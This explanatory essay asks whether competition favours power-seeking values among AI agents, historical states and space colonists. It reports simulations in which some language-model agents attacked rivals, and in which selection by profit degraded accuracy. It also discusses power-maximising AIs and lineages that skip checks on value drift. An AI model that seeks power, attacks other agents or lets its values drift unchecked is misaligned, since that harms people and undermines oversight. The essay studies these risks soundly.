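*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that animals evolved a drive to dominate because they competed for resources, but that people select AIs to be useful and submissive, much as *The Selfish Machine* suggests. This fairly describes what customers choose today, but it answers Christiano only if people can distinguish programs that will stay useful from those that are useful only for now.

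Even genuinely helpful AIs might have no advantage over others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that if some AIs make humanity richer or more capable, all AIs may benefit, including those that contributed nothing. An AI that sacrifices something to help would then fall behind one that does not. In the paper's model, selection favours zero alignment with human interests if targeting (roughly, how accurately rewards and penalties reach the AIs that earned them) falls below a certain threshold.

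### What language-model agents do when resources run short

Researchers have begun to test these ideas by putting language models into small artificial economies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of selection. The researchers gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded version of one used by the five most profitable agents.

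In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. At first the agents got 37 per cent of their answers right, so they lost 215 units a round on average. By the last round, they got 94 per cent right and made a profit. In the other market, wrong answers were free, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. The surviving prompts told the model to work silently and answer at once. In eight of this market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

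The agents never learned the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have been scheming. In a control where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, though with only ten runs this could have been chance. Rewording alone may therefore have caused part of the rise in the first market, but it cannot explain the collapse in the second. The experiment shows that selection can change how AI agents behave, in one case with a harmful side effect that the payment rules did not reward. But it selected for accuracy or brevity, and no agent could take anything from another.

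Most of the other experiments let agents fight or share but provide less evidence about selection. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed models on a grid where moving used two units of energy and staying still used one. An agent that ran out of energy died. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but did not include a goal of survival. In one test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the Claude and GPT-4.1 models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o attacked in only 17 per cent of trials.

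All these percentages are multiples of a sixth, so there were probably only six trials for each model and prompt. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always fetched it when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when the path crossed deadly poison. Three other models crossed the poison every time.

These models acquired their habits in training, not through selection in a struggle for energy. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) emphasises this about its own simulation, where the agents had no instructions on how to behave. When those agents had to compete to survive, attacks made up 9 to 14 per cent of their actions, even under moderate pressure. When every agent survived and they competed only to reproduce, attacks disappeared. The form of competition may therefore matter as much as its intensity. Plentiful food does not guarantee peace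 either. In *TerraLingua* (2026), territorial behaviour was most common when food was abundant, although agents often shared energy more than they acted selfishly.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, changed the agents' values directly. They put 25 GPT-4o agents in a community with three factories that could produce at most 25 units a day, and each agent needed about one unit a day to survive. Prompting every agent to value power kept the population low, and removing benevolence made it collapse. Outcomes worsened abruptly once about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence.

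This suggests that power-seeking is bad for a community, but it does not show that power-seekers do worse than their neighbours. A thief can grow richer than his neighbours while making the village poorer. If agents compete mainly within communities, power-seeking could spread even as the communities shrink. If communities compete with each other, benevolent ones may win, at least in hard times. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) found that altruistic groups of language-model agents did better than other groups in a harsh environment, while mixed groups did better in a rich one.

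Selection over several generations has given mixed results. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the more successful half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. In *The Energy Society* (2026), where agents stop running when they have used up their tokens, the lasting differences in efficiency came from model size. Selection there might favour whichever model used the fewest tokens, whatever its values. None of these experiments yet shows a desire for power spreading because it helped the agents that had it gather resources.

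### Good planning as a substitute for useful desires

An agent can do well under selection because it wants the right things or because it plans well. A squirrel that likes burying nuts will have food in winter even if it doesn't know winter is coming. A person who hates burying nuts but knows about winter will bury just as many. Useful desires and good planning are therefore substitutes, and an agent with too little of both will lose to its rivals.

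If early AI agents plan badly, selection will act mainly on what they like doing. Once agents plan well, it will act more on their patience and skill. The sooner patient planners appear, the less time selection has to wear away values that do not help an agent compete, such as a mild concern for humans.

Suppose three funds start with equal wealth and earn 5 per cent a year. The first fund's goal is growth itself, so it reinvests everything. The second fund's goal is to build as many lighthouses as possible, no matter when, so it reinvests everything until year 300. The third fund's goal is to build lighthouses now, so it spends 3 per cent of its wealth on them each year. After 200 years, the first two funds are equally rich, and the third has about 0.3 per cent as much as either. Selection has nearly eliminated the impatient builder, but it has given the growth fund no advantage over the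 patient builder.

Not every goal can be postponed like this. Someone who wants to feed today's hungry children has to spend money today, and someone with limited wants will stop accumulating wealth, as Ramsey's families did when they reached Bliss.

The patient builder also has to spend its money eventually. If it spends everything in year 300 while its rival is still growing, the rival will own nearly all the remaining wealth. If it always waits, it will never build a lighthouse. If it spends just 1 per cent a year, its wealth will halve relative to its rival's about every 70 years. So a patient planner can behave like a power-seeker and still get what it wants only if the competition ends or a rich agent can at some point safely fall behind.

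### Copying the winner's strategy

The strategy-stealing assumption is that agents with good values can copy any strategy a rival uses to gain resources, and so face no inherent disadvantage. If they start with 80 per cent of the world's resources, they should end up with roughly 80 per cent. Christiano took the idea from a proof about games and applied it to AI in 2019. The proof shows that the second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a method that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that method, since an extra mark never hurts.

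Carlsmith illustrates the assumption with a utilitarian competing against a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both would gather resources in the same way until the end, when the utilitarian would use them to create happy lives and the machine would use them to make paperclips.

An agent has to understand a strategy to copy it. People may be unable to follow the plans of a very capable AI, so they would need equally capable AIs working for them. One objection is that an AI that follows its owner's wishes will also act on the owner's mistakes, and will lose to an AI that pursues its own goal directly. The owner could avoid some mistakes by asking the AI to gain wealth and influence now and leave decisions about how to use them for later. But many owners might not ask for this, and some might hand their resources to an AI that did not share their values.

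Carlsmith thinks the assumption may be false even for agents of equal ability, and is most concerned about locust-like values. (Carlsmith regrets using the word "locust" because it is biasing, and suggests "power maximizer" instead.) Suppose two groups are racing to claim valleys, and a group can reach the next valley a day sooner by burning all the timber in this one. A group that only wants to keep moving and consuming loses nothing by doing this, but a group that wants the timber for houses would destroy what it came for. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that this handicap might be small in space.

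Moral constraints can have a similar effect. A trader who refuses to lie will lose some sales to one who lies. If honesty lowered the growth of traders' wealth by a tenth of a percentage point a year, then after 1,000 years honest traders would have 37 per cent of the wealth they would otherwise have had. Honesty can also bring in sales, because customers return to people they trust, so some scruples may not be a handicap.

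The winning strategy might do harm. If the most productive economy depended on workers who suffered, an agent that wanted to prevent suffering would have to either cause it or fall behind. Carlsmith warns against taking comfort from the recent success of liberal societies, since a century of history has tested few of the possible political systems.

Good agents may also have more to protect. A state that wants to keep its citizens alive must pay for shelters and hospitals, while a rival made up entirely of machines with backups can spend that money on weapons. Carlsmith also suspects that some values may be easier to spread by persuasion, and that reckless agents may gain an advantage by acting while others are still thinking. Agents that do not care whether their values change also need not use resources to preserve them.

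A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that bad agents may have handicaps too. A tyrant may have religious scruples, and a paperclip maximiser has paperclips to protect. Carlsmith conceded that it is slightly unfair to pick the rival with the greatest advantage. But selection also favours such rivals, if they exist, and one could be enough. It matters more whether anyone would create such an agent and let it grow.

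### Races that everyone would rather stop

Carlsmith distinguishes the problem of locust-like values from races that leave all the competitors worse off. Suppose two states each have a budget of 100, and each spends 30 on weapons only because the other does. Neither gains an advantage, and both would prefer to spend the money on something else. They can agree to spend less on weapons, and better technology might make it easier to check that both are keeping the agreement. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many such races.

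A state that liked having weapons would have no reason to sign an agreement to cut them. Its rival could not solve the problem by showing goodwill, because disarming alone would only weaken the rival. Treating both cases as failures of cooperation therefore hides an important difference.

Whether a power maximiser would make a deal depends on what exactly it wants. One that wanted as much wealth as possible in the long run might welcome a treaty that left both sides with 100 instead of 70, but one that wanted to be richer than everyone else, or enjoyed the act of consuming, might gain nothing from it. Some power maximisers would therefore make deals, so coordination could solve more of the problem than the term "power maximiser" suggests.

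To deal with the rest, Carlsmith suggests preventing people from creating such agents, or limiting their growth. That could mean restricting reproduction, technology or military power. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need some limits of this kind, but warns that the authority enforcing them could become tyrannical or end learning and discovery.

### Whether values and competition can come apart

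Ordinary agents might gradually become more like power maximisers, even if nobody set out to create one. Carlsmith describes a pressure to value means for their own sake. Suppose two merchants save for their daughters' education. One stops when the daughter graduates. The other has come to enjoy saving, so carries on and raises children who enjoy it too. After several generations, most of the merchants' wealth could belong to people who save because they like it and no longer remember what the money was for. In economists' models of a taste for wealth, such as Suen's, wanting wealth for its own sake can have the same effect as patience.

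This pressure has much less effect on agents that can keep their own goals from changing. Omohundro and Bostrom both argue that an agent has reason to preserve its final goals, because a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. A patient planner also gains little by coming to value money for its own sake, since it already saves as much as a miser does. Selection could then favour the miser only when the planner began to spend.

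However, agents might sometimes have reason to change their own goals. Omohundro credits Shulman with the idea that an agent might give itself a desire to retaliate, even when retaliating would harm it, and show this desire to rivals to deter them. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make promise-keeping a final goal so that others would trust it. It might also delete parts of its goals that took a lot of resources to store and were unlikely to matter. Competition could therefore change the values of agents in full control of themselves, although they would choose only changes they expected to serve their existing goals.

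The larger disagreement is about whether competition will keep shaping values once AIs build their own successors. Some researchers expect it eventually to stop, because AIs will be able to copy themselves exactly and inspect the minds of the AIs they build. The values present at that time, and each one's share of the resources, would then last. Others reply that a successor worth building is a new design, not a copy. Its designer may be unable to predict what it will want, and even if a part labelled "goals" is left unchanged, the rest of the system may use it differently. They add that the most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest to keep their members' values the same.

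Suppose one lineage of AIs spends 1 per cent of its wealth each year making sure that its successors share its values. Another lineage does no checking, and each year 5 per cent of the wealth still serving its original values passes to successors with other aims. After 70 years, the careless lineage is twice as rich as the careful one, but less than 3 per cent of its wealth still serves the original values. That amount equals about 6 per cent of the careful lineage's wealth. An agent with definite values should therefore pay for the checks, whereas an agent that was happy with any powerful successor would skip them, because the whole of the larger fortune would count as a success.

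Selection of this kind would favour tolerance of changing values more than any particular desire, and its strength would depend on the cost of checking for such changes. If that cost fell to 0.01 per cent of wealth a year, a lineage that didn't check would need about 6,900 years to become twice as rich as one that did. Present-day AI agents are far less reliable than this example assumes. They can drift from their instructions within a single long task, so competition can probably change their values more easily than it could change those of agents able to guarantee that their values stay fixed.

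Hanson argues that competition could continue in other forms even under a world government. But it need not push every population towards the same values, because an agent's success depends on how the others behave. Thieves do badly where most agents punish theft, but a lone punisher among thieves is worse off for punishing them and does not reduce theft. Either pattern could last a long time, and which one a population ends up in may depend on the values its members started with.

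## Whether expansionist states outlasted restrained ones

States have taken land from one another by force for about five thousand years, usually with no higher authority to punish them. If competition favours expansionist values anywhere, it should have favoured them among these states.

### What would count as evidence

A map of Eurasia in 100 CE shows Rome and Han China but not the would-be conquerors who failed. King Pyrrhus of Epirus invaded Italy in 280 BCE, while Rome was also expanding there, and Rome conquered Epirus in 167 BCE. A fair test would classify states by how readily they attacked others, without knowing their fates, and then track how long each one lasted.

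Suppose a region starts with 100 equal states. Fifty attack whenever they see a chance, and fifty never attack. Three centuries later, four of the expansionist states hold 90 per cent of the land, and 15 of the restrained states hold the rest. Only 8 per cent of the expansionist states survived, compared with 30 per cent of the restrained ones. A ruler who mainly wanted the state to last would have done better not to attack. The general claim is about who ends up with the territory, so it could be true even if expansion makes a state less likely to survive.

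A state's expansionism must also outlast its rulers for selection to act on it. Sweden won an empire around the Baltic in the seventeenth century but has not fought a war of its own since 1814.

The evidence comes from particular conquests, computer models and the records of European states, because for most of the past historians have no census comparing how long expansionist and restrained states lasted.

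### Farmers, herders and the Moriori

Archaeologists have estimated that farming spread across Europe at about a kilometre a year. As Assadi describes it, hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming. Ancient DNA shows that the outcome varied. In Britain, Brace and colleagues (2019) found that incoming farmers almost entirely replaced the foragers, while Jones and colleagues (2017) found that people in the Baltic region adopted farming without mixing with those farmers. The spread of farming is only weak evidence that competition favours expansionist values, because farmers could spread just by raising more children than their fields could feed, whether or not they valued expansion.

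The Nuer, a cattle-keeping people in what is now South Sudan, fit the claim more closely. In the nineteenth century they roughly quadrupled their territory, mostly by taking land from their neighbours, the Dinka. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) summarise the anthropologist Raymond Kelly's explanation. Kelly argued that Nuer customs about the cattle a groom's family gave the bride's family held larger tribes together, so the Nuer could send more men into a fight. He also argued that these payments kept up the demand for cattle and grazing land. Many of the defeated Dinka joined Nuer tribes, so Nuer customs spread even though the losers survived.

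The conquest of the Moriori is a clear case of restraint failing. The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, and for centuries had followed a law against killing. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived from the mainland with guns. A Moriori council debated whether to fight and decided to keep the law. The invaders killed roughly one in six Moriori and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only about 100 were left, down from well over 1,500. The law had lasted so long partly because the islands were hard for outsiders to reach.

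### How often groups disappear

Selection among groups matters only if groups disappear often enough. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson tested this in 1995 with anthropologists' records of warfare in New Guinea. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* reports that they found between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of groups died out in each 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7 per cent. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites the same paper for a rate of 10 per cent. At 16.7 per cent, half the groups existing today would be gone in about 95 years, and at 10 per cent in about 165. Soltis and colleagues estimated that a custom that helped groups survive would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of them.

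This is fast enough to shape human history but too slow to explain changes within a few generations. The New Guinea records also don't show what selection favoured because, as Richerson and colleagues point out, they contain little information about the winners' customs. Most members of a defeated clan survived and joined other clans, so a clan's "extinction" usually meant the end of the group rather than the death of its people.

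Constant warfare did not produce large states in New Guinea either. By one estimate, 35 per cent of men among the Mae Enga, a highland people, died from war-related causes. Yet the island has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests whole peoples rarely conquered one another. Turchin attributes this to mountains and dense forest, which confined fighting to neighbouring clans of the same people.

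Genetic evidence for such conflicts elsewhere is disputed. The diversity of male lineages fell sharply in many regions after farming began, and *Cultural hitchhiking and competition between patrilineal kin groups* attributes the fall to competition between clans that traced descent through men. Guyon and colleagues (2024) showed that the fall could have happened peacefully, if such clans split along family lines and some grew faster than others.

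### What models of large states test

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) tries to explain where empires arose by simulating Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. The model divides the land into squares 100 kilometres wide, and each farmed square begins as an independent state. Its people may have institutions that help large groups cooperate, such as a professional bureaucracy, but these take a lot of resources to maintain, so communities lose them much more easily than they gain them.

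A state's power rises with its size and with the number of these institutions. When it attacks a neighbouring square, its chance of success is

(*P*ₐ − *P*_d) / (*P*ₐ + *P*_d)

where *P*ₐ is the attacker's power and *P*_d the defender's. An attacker twice as powerful as the defender wins one time in three, and a weaker attacker always fails. The winner annexes the square and may impose its own institutions there. This becomes more likely as military technology, such as chariots and cavalry, spreads from the Eurasian steppe.

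The researchers compared the results with maps of real states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres. The model explained 65 per cent of the variation in how often each area belonged to such a state. In a version of the model where military technology did not make conquest more decisive, the figure fell to 16 per cent.

This is good evidence that war helped to spread large states, but it does not test whether aggressive states beat restrained ones. Every state in the model is equally ready to attack, and a failed attack does the attacker no harm, so no state can benefit from avoiding a war it would lose. The traits that spread in the model are institutions for cooperation, without which large states tend to break up.

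*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) used data on 373 societies in 35 regions to test 17 possible causes of complexity. It compared more than 100,000 combinations of them to find which best predicted a society's size, layers of hierarchy and sophistication of government a century later. Farming and warfare had the strongest support. Trade, public works, class divisions and belief in moralising gods added little, and a large territory did not itself predict a more complex government.

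They measured warfare by the weapons and armour in use and the spread of iron and cavalry, so a state that armed only to defend itself would score as highly as an aggressive neighbour. They found that dangerous surroundings tend to produce large, well-organised states, which could be true even if the aggressors among them did worse than the defenders.

The same study found that very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry reached a region. For nearly two thousand years afterwards, the maximum size of empires fluctuated around 3 million square kilometres, until gunpowder spread. The Mongols held far more than that in the thirteenth century, but their empire had begun to split into rival parts by the 1260s. If each conquest had reliably enabled further conquest, the largest empires should have kept growing.

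### Expansion that defeats itself

Samuel Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that 41 ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average, and that old empires were about as likely to fall in any given year as young ones. If some empires had lasting traits that made them much harder to destroy, old empires should have been less likely to fall, because the fragile ones would already have gone. The data show no sign of such traits, though 41 cases are too few to rule them out.

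In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder asked why industrial great powers so often expanded beyond the point where it benefited them. Aggression drives other states to ally against the aggressor, and distant conquests can cost more to hold than they bring in. Snyder attributed this overexpansion to domestic politics. In Germany before 1914, landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which antagonised Russia, while the navy and the steel industry wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. Each group got its way by supporting the others' plans, and Germany acquired more enemies than any of them had wanted. Expansionists can therefore win the competition for influence within a state even when their policies hurt that state in its competition with others.

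Japan tried both expansion and restraint. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had unified the country, invaded Korea twice in the 1590s and failed, and his family lost power soon after his death. The Tokugawa shoguns who replaced them ruled from 1603 to 1868 without a major foreign war, though they had won power in battle and let one of their lords conquer the Ryukyu Islands in 1609. The sea also protected them until 1853, when the United States sent warships to press Japan to open its ports. The next government built a modern army and an overseas empire that lasted from 1895 to 1945, less than a fifth as long as Tokugawa rule.

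A conquering dynasty can collapse quickly and still leave a larger state behind. The Qin dynasty finished conquering its Chinese rivals in 221 BCE and collapsed about 15 years later, but the Han dynasty took over much of its territory and system of government and lasted four centuries with one interruption. Qin expansion therefore counts as a failure if we measure the survival of dynasties, but as a success if we measure the spread of large states.

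### Why small European states lasted

The sociologist Charles Tilly summed up European history in the phrase "war made the state and the state made war". He argues in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* that rulers needed money to defeat their rivals, and that the offices they set up to collect it grew into the modern state. Duck of Minerva's *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* gives the usual figures for the result: Europe had as many as 500 independent states in 1500, and four centuries later it had about 30.

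Scott Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* disputes this account, using data on all European states between 1100 and 1790. It finds that small states continued to thrive long after large armies and artillery should have made them unable to survive. It attributes differences in size mainly to economic development, because rich towns could afford to stay independent. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) compared borders with records of wars from 1490 to 1790 and found that war was crucial to the expansion of European states. These findings are compatible, because war may explain how France grew even if a rich city on the Rhine could remain independent.

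However, Abramson's data stop just before many of the small states disappeared. The Holy Roman Empire had about 300 territories in 1790, and the German Confederation that followed it in 1815 had 39 members. Napoleon caused much of this consolidation, but France lost nearly all its conquests, while Prussia and Bavaria kept many of their gains.

The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt (1994) argues in *Institutional selection in international relations* that the form of a state mattered more than its size. In his account, sovereign states with fixed borders gained an economic advantage by standardising such things as weights and measures, and this also helped them wage war. They could also make firmer agreements with one another. The Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading towns, had no clear borders and no ruler who could hold every member to a treaty. City-states could have both, so they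 could survive among much larger neighbours.

Some historians reject the comparison with natural selection. *Beyond the Tilly Thesis* argues that it wrongly pictures medieval Europe as a world of sovereign states and total wars, whereas dynasties usually fought limited wars. Dynasties could also gain kingdoms without fighting, as when James VI of Scotland inherited the English throne in 1603. Acharya and Lee (2018), in *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System*, compare rulers to firms in a cartel. In their account, rulers benefited from respecting one another's borders because they avoided competing for subjects and could keep taxes high.

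The tiny republic of San Marino has outlived most of its conquering neighbours. It last gained territory in 1463, and in 1797 it declined Napoleon's offer of more land. Napoleon ended the much larger Republic of Venice the same year. But San Marino is as hand-picked an example as Rome. According to Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state*, which draws on maps from 800 to 1850, the average European state with at least one city survived for less than a century.

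### Copying successful states

A practice can spread through selection, in which states without it disappear and others take their land, or through imitation, in which those states survive and adopt it. Its spread alone therefore does not show that states without it died out.

Weapons seem to have spread largely by imitation. *Rise of the war machines* traces military technology over almost 10,000 years and finds that it depended on world population, connections between regions, and breakthroughs such as ironworking and horse riding, but little on the size or government of individual states. Copying can also start a new round of selection. Soon after Western weapons reached Hawaii in the late eighteenth century, one ruler, Kamehameha I, used them to bring the whole archipelago under his control.

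Assadi thinks choice and imitation explain more of modern history than selection does. This matters for values because a peaceful state can copy a rival's cannon without copying the rival's ambitions, much as the strategy-stealing assumption requires. Switzerland kept a large citizen army for generations without using it for conquest. But ambitions can spread too. After 1868, Japan's leaders copied European armies and then the European practice of acquiring colonies.

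### Conquest since 1945

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal notes in *State Death* (2007) that about half the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. Most of them ended violently, and buffer states between two rival powers were at greatest risk because each rival feared that the other would seize the buffer first. Poland was such a buffer until Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves in the eighteenth century. A state's survival could therefore depend more on its location than on how much it sought to expand.

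After 1945 the violent death of states almost stopped. Fazal credits a norm against conquest, which the United States supported, and argues that powerful states began replacing foreign governments instead of annexing their countries. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition reversed the conquest within seven months. Nuclear weapons may also have contributed by discouraging large wars. Because both winners and losers now survive wars, as Schenoni observes in *Bringing War Back In*, selection among states is much weaker.

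Dan Altman (2020) found that attempts to conquer part of another state have remained far more common since 1945 than earlier researchers thought. Attackers increasingly chose small areas with few people and no garrison, seized them quickly, and hoped that the owner would not go to war. Altman concluded that states have mainly avoided aggression likely to start a war and have been less reluctant to change borders.

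Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 broke with this pattern. Russia failed to capture Kyiv but occupied roughly a fifth of the country, and it declared four more regions part of Russia, as it had Crimea in 2014. In a 2025 essay, *Conquest Is Back*, Fazal warned that a peace deal recognising such gains could make conquest normal again. The norm against conquest has held better against the destruction of whole states than against the seizure of land, and it may weaken further if seizing land brings lasting rewards.

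### When conquest pays

Expansion did best where one side had a large military advantage and could keep what it took. The Māori invaders had guns and faced people who would not fight. The Nuer could gather larger forces than the Dinka and absorb the people they defeated. On the open plains near the steppe, cavalry could cross long distances, and states with strong institutions could govern the land they won.

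Restraint lasted longer under defence dominance, when holding territory is much easier than taking it. Seas, mountains and allies willing to fight an aggressor can create this condition. It can also end suddenly, as it did for the Moriori, whom the sea protected for centuries until their enemies found a ship.

Historical evidence indicates that states able to organise large armies displaced many that could not, and that much of the world's land passed to conquerors or their successors. The evidence that expansionist states lasted longer than restrained ones is much weaker, because most studies measure military strength or the intensity of war, and a strong state may not seek more land.

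## How a space frontier could select for speed

Settlers moving out among the stars might find nobody there for a very long time, in which case arriving first would matter more than winning wars. Frontier selection happens at the edge of an expanding population, where only the fastest spreaders remain. Slower settlers may prosper, but further back. In 1998 Hanson worked out how this selection would change colonists who had been racing one another for long enough.

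### From seed to seed

In Hanson's model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", a resource-rich place such as a star. It grows into a colony, which builds new seeds and launches them towards more distant oases. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy most seeds on the way, and the survivors land and start new colonies. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis they have not reached, so the first seed to land gets it.

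Each colony chooses how long to grow before launching, how many seeds to send, how far and how fast they fly, how well to armour them, and what kind of oasis to aim for. The strategy that stays at the edge is the one that solves

maximise *x* / *T*, subject to *R* / (*C* × *A*) ≥ 1

Here *x* is the distance a seed flies, and *T* is the time from one landing to the next, including growth and flight. *R* is the colony's resources available for seeds, *C* is the amount each seed requires, and *A* is the number of seeds that must be launched for one to arrive. The condition requires each colony to found at least one more on average, or the lineage will die out.

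Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those remaining are lost every five light years. A colony has the resources to send 4 seeds after 20 years, 16 after 30 and 64 after 60.

| Years of growth | Seeds sent | Flight (light years) | Survivors | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 40 | 25% |
| 30 | 16 | 20 | 1 | 70 | 29% |
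| 60 | 64 | 30 | 1 | 120 | 25% |
| 30 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 50 | 20% |

Growing for 30 years and flying 20 light years gives the highest average speed. The colonies in the last row each found four others, but after 1,000 years they are only 200 light years from home, while the fastest lineage is about 286 light years out. They could keep up by sending the same seeds twice as far and accepting that only one would survive. Whenever more than one seed per colony survives, a lineage can gain speed this way by giving up some survivors. Hanson concludes that at a stable edge exactly one seed per colony survives on average, however many set out.

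The example also shows why colonists should not leave too early. Between years 20 and 30, the number of seeds a colony can send doubles every five years, so waiting is worthwhile. After that, it doubles only every fifteen years. Hanson shows that if seeds die at a constant rate per light year, colonies at the edge launch only once their growth has begun to slow.

In this model, if better armour halves the rate of loss, a colony needs only the square root of the number of seeds it needed before. Four armoured seeds could replace the sixteen in the table, and a million could replace a trillion.

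Colonists selected in this way are patient only about benefits that keep pace with the frontier. They value a colony at the edge in a million years as much as one there today. They care less about anything that falls behind, so they might prefer a mine they could exhaust in a decade to one that would yield steadily for a billion years. A frontier could therefore favour people who discount the future very little but still ruin every place they live in.

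### What the wave leaves behind

Despite the paper's title, Hanson expects the race to leave some resources unused, because colonists in a hurry would ignore those that take too long to exploit. Dismantling a star, for example, might give too slow a return. Few colonists would stay behind, and Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched.

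Hanson used this to argue that such a wave might already have passed Earth. Astronomers see vast amounts of unused starlight and gas, and the model allows for a single untouched oasis in a large quiet region. It also predicts things nobody has found, including a distant "wall" of fresh activity, a shortage of resources that could support rapid growth, and debris from old colonies and failed seeds.

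The paper doesn't estimate what share of all resources the race would consume. Hanson admits that its account of the interior is also incomplete, because slower colonists with different preferences might follow and use what the first wave ignored. A second wave from the same origin, travelling at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would reach about half the volume. The model is therefore a better guide to who would be at the edge than to who would own the space behind it.

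### Colonists who fall behind or stay put

Hanson's 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* returned to the subject of the interior, the region behind the frontier. "Hardscrapple" means tough and without luxuries, and colonists at the edge live that way because they put almost everything into growth and travel. Hanson thought there was at least a 5 per cent chance that the chapter's assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

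Even colonists with the best strategy will sometimes be unlucky and fall behind. Others will have taken the best oases, so the latecomers accept poorer ones, stay longer and send out more seeds on slower, shorter flights. They also become risk-seeking, because a colonist ten years behind the edge gains little from a safe flight that leaves the gap unchanged, and may prefer a gamble that will either close it or end in disaster. Selection among investors usually works against people who stake everything like this, but a lineage of colonists can spread its bets over many seeds whose risks are largely independent.

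A few colonists might also give up the race and settle down. Leaving them a tiny part of a colony's resources would hardly slow its lineage, so selection acts only weakly against doing so. The settlers could develop their oasis and send seeds to empty ones nearby until the region was full. Hanson assumes defence dominance, meaning that capturing even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources than the oasis is worth, so the first settlers could keep their territory indefinitely.

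This weakens the link between winning the race and owning most of the territory. Suppose two lineages hold equal parts of the frontier. The Hawthorns leave settlers at one oasis in ten, and the Rowans at one in a thousand. If all the settlers then spread equally well, the Hawthorns will end up with about 99 per cent of the interior. Both lineages are equally fast, so the outcome depends on how often they leave settlers, a habit that the race put little selection pressure on. Hanson says such habits could be somewhat arbitrary.

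The crucial period for coordinating to prevent the race begins when competing groups can first settle other stars. While the economy near Earth is growing quickly, later and richer expeditions can overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once that growth slows, they no longer can, and threats or rewards cannot reach colonists who are far enough ahead. A stable government could prevent this only if colonists everywhere kept their neighbours, their descendants and their own future selves from changing much.

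Even without such control, selection would have little opportunity to act if settlement happened in a few long jumps. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) also grants that any one civilization may have only a tiny chance of entering such a race.

### What extra speed costs

Nothing can travel faster than light, and the energy needed rises steeply as a seed approaches that limit. Its kinetic energy is

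(*γ* − 1)*mc*², where *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *m* is the seed's mass, *v* its speed and *c* the speed of light. The table gives the energy as a multiple of *mc*², which is what the seed's mass would yield if fully converted to energy.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Kinetic energy | Years to fly 1,000 light years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 6.1 | 1,010 |
| 99.9% | 21.4 | 1,001 |

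A seed needs about 3.5 times as much energy to reach 99.9 per cent of light speed as to reach 99 per cent. Over 1,000 light years, the extra speed saves nine years. If the first to arrive gets everything, nine years could be decisive against an equally matched rival. But a colony that uses more energy on each seed can send fewer of them.

In Hanson's model, extra speed is worthwhile if the colony can use the time saved to grow enough to supply the additional resources and make up for any extra losses. Suppose seeds require only energy and faster flight is no more dangerous. A colony can then launch the faster seeds nine years later and still have them arrive at the same time. To send as many seeds, it must grow 3.5-fold in those nine years, doubling about every five. For a flight of ten light years, it would have only 33 days to grow that much.

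*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) gives the speed of a settlement front as the distance of each hop divided by the sum of flight time and building time. If hops are ten light years long and each colony takes 100 years to build its next seed, the extra flight speed makes the front less than 0.1 per cent faster, while building the seed in 90 years would make it 10 per cent faster. A frontier of short hops would therefore select much more strongly for fast building than for fast flight.

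Long flights reverse this. According to *Space races*, delaying a launch by a year is worthwhile on a journey of a billion light years if it makes the ship faster by just a billionth of light speed. Gathering resources first can also beat an early start. In one of the paper's examples, a rich group leaves at once for a target 200 light years away and takes 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years if it also left at once, but it can arrive in 214 years by first collecting resources nearby.

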